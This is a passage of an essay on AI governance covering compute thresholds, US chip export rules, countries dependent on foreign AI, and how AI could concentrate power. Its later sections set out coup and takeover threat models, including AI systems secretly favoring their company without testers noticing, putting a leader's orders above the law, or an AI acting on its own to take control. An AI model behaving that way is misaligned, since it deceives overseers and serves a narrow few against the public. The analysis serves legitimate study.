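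Concentration makes an order to stop an AI model easier to carry out, because officials would need to reach only a few executives and data centers. But it may make officials less willing to issue the order. If a handful of companies supply the models that hospitals, banks and the armed forces use, stopping one of those models would also cause harm.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, showed both the government's power over the laboratory and its dependence on it. As Segal recounts, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. The episode had little to do with enforcing safety rules. A power to stop models would need limits that keep officials from using it in disputes like this one, and the court review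 in the FRONTIER Act is one such limit.

### Governing AI through chips

Officials can find a data center much more easily than they can find out what a researcher knows. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. They argued that compute is detectable, because large data centers need a lot of space and power, and excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips to someone but can't take back a published algorithm. Governments can also count chips, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is training large models, steer resources toward useful projects, and enforce rules by cutting off violators. Sastry and colleagues warned that careless use of these tools could invade privacy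 and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

Critics attack the link between computing power and danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss some risky models and catch harmless ones. Algorithms also improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over three years that is 4.5 halvings:

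10^26 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4 × 10^24

A capability that took 10^26 operations at first would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, far below the threshold. Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a filter for choosing which models to examine closely, and that new capabilities still appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That reply holds for the first laboratory to reach a dangerous capability but not for later imitators.

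Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI in few hands creates single points of failure and makes society less resilient. A government could use compute governance only to collect information, without restricting who can build AI. But a government that knows where the chips are could also more easily decide who gets them, as the United States already does with export controls.

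President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State laws have kept that threshold but changed which compute counts toward it. New York includes the compute a developer uses to modify a model after its original training, which matters because laboratories now do much more of this. It doesn't include the compute used to run the finished model, although thousands of copies working as agents can do things that one copy can't.

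The threshold is also much easier to cross. Suppose each of the million H100-equivalents in Abilene can do about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed:

10^26 / (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds

That is about three days. In 2026 Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models over the threshold and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As the number grows, lawmakers will have to use other tests to single out the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

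Customs records and satellite images have made chips easier to count, but the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of chips smuggled into China could still cover the entire supply of more than one laboratory. In the United States, finding out what the chips are used for is harder than counting them. To learn whether OpenAI is training a new model in Abilene or answering customers' questions, an official has to ask OpenAI, or perhaps Oracle, which might be able to tell from the pattern of traffic between the chips.

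## Countries that depend on foreign AI

A government can regulate AI through chips only if it has legal authority over them, and most countries have no significant stock of AI chips. Their hospitals and ministries use AI that runs on machines abroad, under contracts with foreign companies. Brazil can at least threaten to close its market of more than 200 million people to those companies, but the same threat from Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have little effect.

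### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose a clinic in Nairobi uses an American chatbot to summarize patient records. The clinic depends on a foreign model, and on foreign compute if the model runs in a data center in Europe. If Kenya built its own data center, the chips would still come from abroad. A foreign government may also have legal authority over the data center, whoever owns it.

A foreign AI laboratory can close a clinic's account in minutes. A cloud company can too, though the clinic may be able to move to another one within weeks. A chip embargo would take longer to hurt the clinic, because chips already installed keep running for years.

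Dependence on foreign AI also exposes a country to foreign law, a risk that is easy to overlook. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when the data are stored abroad, and China has similar powers over Chinese companies. Sanctions can also affect people abroad who use American services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

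### Compute North and Compute South

In a 2024 study, Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins made the first attempt to map which countries have AI compute that outsiders can rent. They covered three large American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three large Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each company sells its service by "cloud region", a group of data centers in one area. The researchers recorded which AI chips customers could rent in every region and interviewed experts about the pattern.

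"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorts countries into three groups by the AI chips they host. "Compute North" countries host chips powerful enough to train advanced models. "Compute South" countries host weaker or older chips, better suited to running finished models. "Compute Desert" countries host none. A Compute South government may be able to regulate how companies use AI on its territory, but advanced models are trained elsewhere.

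The New York Times published newer counts from the Oxford team in 2025. Only 32 countries had AI data centers of this kind. American companies operated 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, so the Americans had about two-thirds of the total:

87 / (87 + 39 + 6) ≈ 66 percent

These are counts of places, so a hub with 1,000 chips counts as much as one with 100,000. They also leave out clusters that companies keep for themselves. The counts are therefore a better guide to which countries have nothing than to how far ahead the leaders are.

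*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) extended the census to nine providers with about 70 percent of the world market. It examined how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. An Amazon data center in Frankfurt filled with Nvidia chips is German by location but American by ownership and chip supply. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a single chip maker powers almost all of the infrastructure. Hardly any country outside the United States and China passes all three tests, and China passes the third only with chips that are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's.

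### How dependence becomes leverage

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call a state's use of its authority over a network's central points "weaponized interdependence". These hubs form because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state can use them to watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut out a rival, which they call the chokepoint effect.

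Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

In their account, a state with a hub also needs agencies and laws that can direct private companies to use it as leverage, which is why the United States has used its hubs more than Europe has. Using this leverage also weakens it over time. Russia and China both built their own payment messaging systems after seeing how SWIFT could be used against countries, though neither system has replaced SWIFT.

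Brookings (2026) lists choke points for AI in minerals, energy, hardware, networks, data and models. Although TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, the United States has authority over most of the AI chip supply because its export rules cover products made abroad with American technology, which every advanced chip plant uses.

### The American rule of November 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls covered shipments of hardware, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country without importing anything, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provided Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. It is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

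Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 confirmed that, since 2023, subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a license to buy chips wherever they were located, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). So before November, a Chinese laboratory could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that its own Malaysian subsidiary could not buy without a license. Some subsidiaries may have bought chips without one, because the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, and Quartz (2026) reported doubts about which restrictions remained in force.

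The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. For an H100, that is about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

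989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speed assumed in the Abilene example (40 percent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second per chip), 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in American state laws. The threshold therefore covers rentals far too small to train a frontier model, including those a Chinese company uses for experiments or to answer customers' questions.

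Operators can't easily get under the threshold by spreading customers across data centers, because data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers after buying the chips. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rents them to a Chinese developer. Neither party is American, but the Malaysian company has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or it may "face future export restrictions." The Commerce Department also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

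Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one can. Tang reported that data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users. The license requirement is an example of what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint, and the customer list is an example of what they call a panopticon.

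Chinese laboratories expect to release models more slowly. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays at DeepSeek and to Z.AI's GLM-5.5. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that the gap with American rivals could be as long as nine months.

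It is hard to tell how much of this the rule will cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, at the same time. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete cutoff, whereas the rule allows for licenses. In January 2026 the administration had loosened one control, according to Baker McKenzie, when it began considering sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would deny them.

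### Forecasts of a second Great Divergence

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI will cause another Great Divergence, the historians' term for the period when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. It collects other economists' estimates of how much AI could add to output, which range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Most of the estimates cover either the United States or the whole world, so they can't show how the gains would divide between countries, and the council makes no projection of its own. The paper also leaves aside AI that could do everything people can.

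The council relies on indicators instead, and on most of them the United States ranks first, China second and the European Union third. Private investment in AI in China was $9 billion in 2024, about a twelfth of the American amount. The Chinese state also spends heavily, by one estimate $56 billion in 2025, so the private figures exaggerate the gap. The paper's last part praises the administration's policies, and the council had an incentive to present the American lead as large.

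In a model by Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), firms in rich countries gain more by replacing workers with machines because wages there are higher. As the machines improve, investment moves toward rich countries, and output in poor ones may fall for a time. If machines replace mainly unskilled workers, poor countries can lose permanently because unskilled labor, which they have most of, becomes less valuable. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, also at the IMF, later estimated that AI would add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, assuming that poor countries stay less exposed to AI, less prepared to use it and less able to get it.

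Even a modest difference in growth matters over time. A country whose income per person grows two percentage points faster than that of the United States closes a fourfold income gap in about 70 years. If AI raised American output by 15 percent over ten years, near the top of the range estimated by the consulting firm PwC, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. If that continued and the poorer country gained nothing from AI, catching up would take about 230 years.

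Countries that depend on foreign AI are unlikely to gain nothing from it. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, according to research that the council cites. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. The council also suggests that poor countries might skip a stage, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. But phone companies could earn back the cost of a mast from local customers, and a data center in a country with an unreliable grid is less certain to earn back its cost that way.

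### What open models change

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against a lasting divergence between countries. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. They trail the best American models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

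Chinese open-weight models grew from about 1 percent of traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who shop around on price, so its figures overstate how common these models are among ordinary users. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people elsewhere.

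Running an open model costs far less than making one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

A ministry could start with two servers of eight chips each, at very roughly $300,000 per server. By comparison, the Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. Once the ministry has the weights, no foreign company can close its account or read its documents. An embargo would stop it from expanding, but its existing servers would keep running.

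How much a delay of several months costs depends on the use. For summarizing patient records it may hardly matter. For longer tasks it matters more. The council cites the finding of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, that the length of task an AI agent can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, nine months is a factor of

2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4

so when the best model can handle an eight-hour task, one nine months behind can handle a little over three hours. The delay matters most in cyber defense, where an attacker may have the newer model.

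Open weights also leave a country dependent on the next release. A Chinese company can stop publishing its best models at any time, and if American rules double the interval between Moonshot's models, users in Kenya and Brazil will wait longer too. Chinese law requires chatbots offered in China to keep to official positions on matters such as Taiwan, and some of these restrictions carry over into the published weights. A UN scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Users can train downloaded weights further on local text, though, which is usually impossible with a private model.

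### The options of middle powers

Countries that are too rich to be ignored and too small to build a frontier laboratory have tried several things, often at once.

The most expensive is a national model built from scratch. The council's paper puts the growth in the cost of training frontier models at about 2.5 times a year. If that has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a comparable effort would now cost

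$490 million × 2.5^1.4 ≈ $1.8 billion

and the model would be out of date within a year. Switzerland took a cheaper course in 2025 with Apertus, an open model of up to 70 billion weights that its universities trained on a public supercomputer. Apertus can't compete with frontier models, but it covers more than 1,000 languages and has published training data. Its builders also learned how to train a model, which may be worth more to the country than the model itself.

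Pooling compute spreads the cost. The European Union has planned up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and €20 billion to help pay for them. India subsidizes access to around 38,000 chips for its startups and researchers. The five European sites would have 500,000 chips in total, while the data center in Abilene, Texas has the equivalent of a million H100s, though the gap would be smaller if the European chips are newer than H100s. Governments that pool compute have to agree on where to put the machines and who gets to use them first. The chips will still be mostly Nvidia's and subject to American export rules.

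A country can instead ask a larger power to guarantee its access. The United States offers this through Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. In return, the country gives up some freedom in foreign policy, since the guarantor will expect it to keep chips away from the guarantor's rivals. The country also can't be sure how long the guarantee will last. President Biden's rule of January 2025 would have given 18 allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and capped sales to most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland. President Trump's administration dropped it four months later. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, in December 2025, and eleven months later it was one of the five countries singled out for new licenses.

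Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign AI" products that keep data and computing inside a customer's borders. Stanford HAI surveyed these products and concluded that they often change the form of a country's dependence without reducing it. In the Oxford study's terms, they change where the compute is but not who owns it or who supplies the chips. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act goes further, with four tiers that require more European ownership for more sensitive uses. This protects the most important systems and lets other buyers choose the cheapest service, but hospitals and ministries in the upper tiers may have to pay more for weaker services.

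Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it relies on at each layer of the AI stack, finds second suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch. This is the cheapest option and probably the most useful for a country with a small budget. It works better for models, where a dozen developers compete, than for chips, where the second supplier also uses TSMC to make its chips.

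### The UN, the Paris Call and who stayed out

Smaller countries have also tried to influence the rules. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which included 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

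On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He said that power was moving from states to a few companies and people. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that AI companies should be held to account as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

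The summit's participants asked for shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Nobody has yet said who would pay for them. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, made the most specific demand. Asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, she said it should be a condition of the sale. Barbados could already block a service at its own border. A switch required by contract would let it stop an AI agent running on servers elsewhere, but the company would have to build the switch.

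The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is narrower, and companies also signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French laboratory Mistral. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. By the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

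The United States and China, where more than four-fifths of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak to be effective, and it contains no shared limits on risk. The US government has preferred an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, which President Trump and a group of executives signed in September, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

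The signers have some leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, though so far the Dutch government has mostly used this leverage to support American controls on China. Macron wants countries to make the Call's principles a condition of access to their markets. Illinois, New York and California, with a combined population of about 70 million, came close to setting a national standard, and the European Union has 450 million people. But France can't close the European market by itself, and the other EU governments would have to agree to turn the voluntary declaration into law.

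## From a few locations to control by a few people

Rulers and company heads need other people to carry out their decisions, which limits what they can do. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

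Some researchers fear that AI could remove this limit. Someone who controlled AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would need to persuade far fewer people. Most of this research doesn't address the separate question of whether it matters that the leading laboratories are close together.

### From a few projects to a few people

About a dozen companies train models near the frontier, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think the number may shrink because fewer and fewer companies can afford the training costs. They make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought on how a small group could seize a state. Governments might also merge private projects to keep the technology from rivals, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

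Access could narrow inside each project too. Laboratories use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release a model that excels at hacking or weapons design. Most employees might lose access to such a model, while a chief executive or head of state could insist on access.

Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, as Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Anyone leading such an effort has to convince all those people that it is at least acceptable, but may not have to convince an AI workforce. Davidson and coauthors calculate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if the systems use computing power as efficiently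 as the human brain does.

AI systems won't obey one person by default, and many people will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state could demand that military AI put the leader's orders first, and in a war few officials might object. A company head could have AI systems secretly favor the company, and outside testers with weaker AI might not notice. Neither would need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

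A small lead in AI may also widen by itself. As Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, the same few months will contain much more progress. At the pace METR measured, with task lengths doubling about every seven months, agents from a laboratory three months ahead can handle tasks about a third longer than its rival's agents can:

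2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35

If progress became ten times as fast, with a doubling every 0.7 months, the same three months would make the tasks almost 20 times as long:

2^(3/0.7) ≈ 19.5

Cotra fears that the police and armed forces would then have no defense against the leader's AI except that AI itself. The rival would still reach the same point three months later. For the lead to last, the leader would have to use those months to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as buying up chips, sabotaging competitors, or getting the government to restrict them.

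### Coups, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

A coup requires someone to decide to take power, and Davidson and coauthors worry most that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects will try.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without anyone intending it. People influence companies, governments and culture by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. As AI does more of the work, people lose that influence. A company that keeps people in its decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may loosen its rules so that its own companies can keep up. The result doesn't have to favor a small group. Owners and presidents who rely on AI for their decisions could lose their influence as well, leaving no human in control.

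A government funded by oil can neglect its schools because its income doesn't depend on a productive population. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect. In fiscal 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of US federal revenue, and most of that came from people's pay. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would lose one reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

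Political scientists dispute how much oil harms democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. But even the richest oil states have needed soldiers, police and officials, so AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil ever has.

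The curse would mainly affect governments that tax AI companies. In a country without such companies, AI could shrink the wages that the government taxes and bring in little new revenue. That government would still need its citizens, but it would have less to spend on them.

These dangers can worsen one another. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies gain political influence without a coup. By 2032 they supply most US federal tax revenue, and one of them holds three of the nine seats on an AI council. When the president proposes to block a merger between two of the companies, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about whether the most important danger is the seizure of power, the concentration of wealth, or interference with what people know.

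### Forethought's estimates

Few people have tried to estimate how likely this is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the LessWrong forum user nonplus, appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November. It gives a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

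Without those assumptions the probability is different. Someone who thought superintelligence 80 percent likely this century, and gave a 60 percent chance that its developers would then solve the control problem, would get

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. That leaves out the chance that a small group takes control with weaker AI.

Routes involving a president, prime minister or dictator make up more than half of the 23 percent. The two most likely routes are an autocratic country pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company's home government can notice the growing threat and step in.

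These figures are all one writer's judgments, with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the calculation can make the numbers consistent without making them accurate. Agreement from other writers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 80,000 Hours counts only a few dozen people working on the problem, and Hadshar wrote its introduction to the problem as well as part of the report on coups.

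The ranking of the routes is also open to question. China, the autocracy best placed to overtake the democracies, has received only about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022. But that could change over a century, and an autocracy could steal a model instead of training one. A government also might not notice a company's growing power in time. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission mid-year. OpenAI confirmed this only in September.

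### What location adds

The estimates classify the danger by who takes control, so they can't show how much clustering contributes to it. Suppose six equally capable laboratories, all in San Francisco, move without any change in their staff, chips or models.

Most of the argument would still hold if the AI companies were spread over six American cities. AI could still replace workers, a lead could still grow as fast, and the federal government would have the same authority over all six cities. California would lose some tax revenue, and its attorney general would find it harder to get the companies' records, but no state government could stop a company that was able to threaten the US military.

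If the laboratories were farther apart, their staff would know one another less well. In the Bay Area, people at rival laboratories have often worked together, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. A shared social circle could lead them all to the same mistaken idea of what is acceptable, or make it easier for their bosses to strike a quiet deal. It could also help expose a plot, because employees have friends at other laboratories to tell and other jobs to go to. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023, they could probably have done so without moving away from the Bay Area, which made the threat more credible. There seems to be no research on whether the harmful or the protective effect is stronger. The protective effect would weaken as AI took over the employees' work.

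Moving the laboratories to different countries would change much more, because location helps determine which government can compel, protect or seize them. A government can order a company to hand over records or fill government orders first. It can also help guard the company's secrets and block its sale to foreigners. Seizure is rarer, but in 1952 President Truman took over most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

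The government also has to be strong enough to stop a laboratory. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May was about six times the yearly output of Barbados. If a laboratory that size moved there, Barbados would have legal authority over it but little practical ability to stop it. The finding that company heads are the smaller danger therefore depends on the laboratories being in countries with powerful governments.

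A company can also answer to more than one government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Britain could question DeepMind's staff and search its offices, while the United States could put pressure on Google.

Suppose the six laboratories are divided equally among three countries, and each country's leader has a 10 percent chance of seizing the laboratories there and using them to take control. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least one leader does so is

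1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27 percent

and the probability that all three do is

0.1^3 = 0.1 percent

If all six laboratories were in one country, there would be a 10 percent chance that its leader would seize them all. Spreading them across countries is much safer if two laboratories aren't enough to dominate the other four, because the other governments could resist. But if a leader could pull ahead of everyone else with just two, spreading them out would nearly triple the danger. Which countries the laboratories moved to would also matter a great deal, because real governments differ far more than the ones in this example. A move from a democracy to an autocracy could add to the largest risk on nonplus's list.

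### One government over the leading laboratories

Nearly all of the strongest laboratories are American, so one government can act against any of them, which makes a takeover by a company head less likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as closer to work in progress, suggests that a government-led project might be safer than a private one, because nobody designed or tested corporate governance for holding political power. Nobody inside a company can remove a founder who holds a majority of the voting shares, whereas voters can remove a president.

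The same government can become the danger. A president who wanted a laboratory's help could choose among several and pressure any that refused. The Pentagon applied a mild form of this pressure when it designated Anthropic, which was resisting the government's wishes, a supply chain risk.

The government can also choose not to check the companies. The self-regulation agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed in September is only "morally binding." According to Görgen, it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Outsiders therefore have less information about what the companies and the president might do together, though the agreement falls far short of a joint seizure of power.

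The first people to gain concentrated control of AI may not keep it. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* suggests that a frontier company would be a tempting target for a power-hungry politician or an AI system acting on its own, and that a smaller group of people is easier to corrupt or coerce. If those people all live in one country, a single government can put pressure on all of them.

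### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that AI will spread through society fast enough for this to happen. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations change more slowly. They see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

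In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence may not make it possible to run a bureaucracy without people.

Autocrats have a strong motive to try anyway. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that a dictator's ablest subordinates are also the best placed to mount a coup, so dictators have usually picked loyal mediocrities and governed badly as a result. AI could monitor subordinates or take over their work. China has tried monitoring its officials with an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which the South China Morning Post reported in 2019 had caught more than 8,700 of them since 2012. Local officials had good reason to dislike the system, and the newspaper reported that only about 30 counties and cities had used it and some had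 switched it off.

Defenders of the coup argument reply that a coup doesn't need AI to spread through the whole economy. It might take only a few automated military units, and fear of a foreign enemy could push an army to adopt them quickly. A laboratory can also use its own best model without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to the intelligence curse argument, which requires AI to replace most people's work, than to the coup argument.

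Another objection is that the leading laboratories are too close together for one of them to dominate. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would help everyone else defend themselves. Cotra replies that the gap could grow quickly once AI automates research, and that a company could keep its best model to itself. The objection is stronger if physical limits slow the leader down. Even a very good weapon design needs a factory, for example, and rivals would be catching up while the leader built it. Competition does less to restrain a head of government, because even if three equally matched American companies kept one another in check, a president able to compel all three would control everything they had.

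The last objection is that democracies already have working checks. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and few democracies have slid all the way into dictatorship. Voters can also resist wealthy AI donors, many of whose candidates lost in 2026. AI might even strengthen these checks. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to test politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements.

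Hadshar answered this objection in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, arguing that checks that "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" may not carry over to AI. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. If AI progress became ten times as fast, each two-year term would contain as much progress as 20 years do now. Courts would face the same problem. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to rule that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills, but at ten times the pace, that would equal about a year and a half of progress. The ruling also depended on people obeying it. Truman returned the mills at once. If he had refused, officials and soldiers would have had to decide whether to keep carrying out his orders, whereas AI systems trained to put the president's orders first would carry them out.

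## When concentrated control of AI is legitimate

In April 2026, Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, applied to Anthropic for early access to a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* (McLeod, 2026) reported that Capitec had passed a first stage of the process with Amazon's cloud division and was in talks with Anthropic. Anthropic hadn't seized power from anyone and had reasons to be careful about who used the model, but a South African bank still had to persuade a company in San Francisco before it could use the best available tool for protecting itself.

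People in Ohio or Kenya might object to such an arrangement even if Anthropic chose well. A survey can't settle whether they would be right, because that is a question about normative legitimacy. The main theories of legitimacy imply different answers, particularly about Kenya.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays press reports, names 14 of the countries, none of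 them in Africa.

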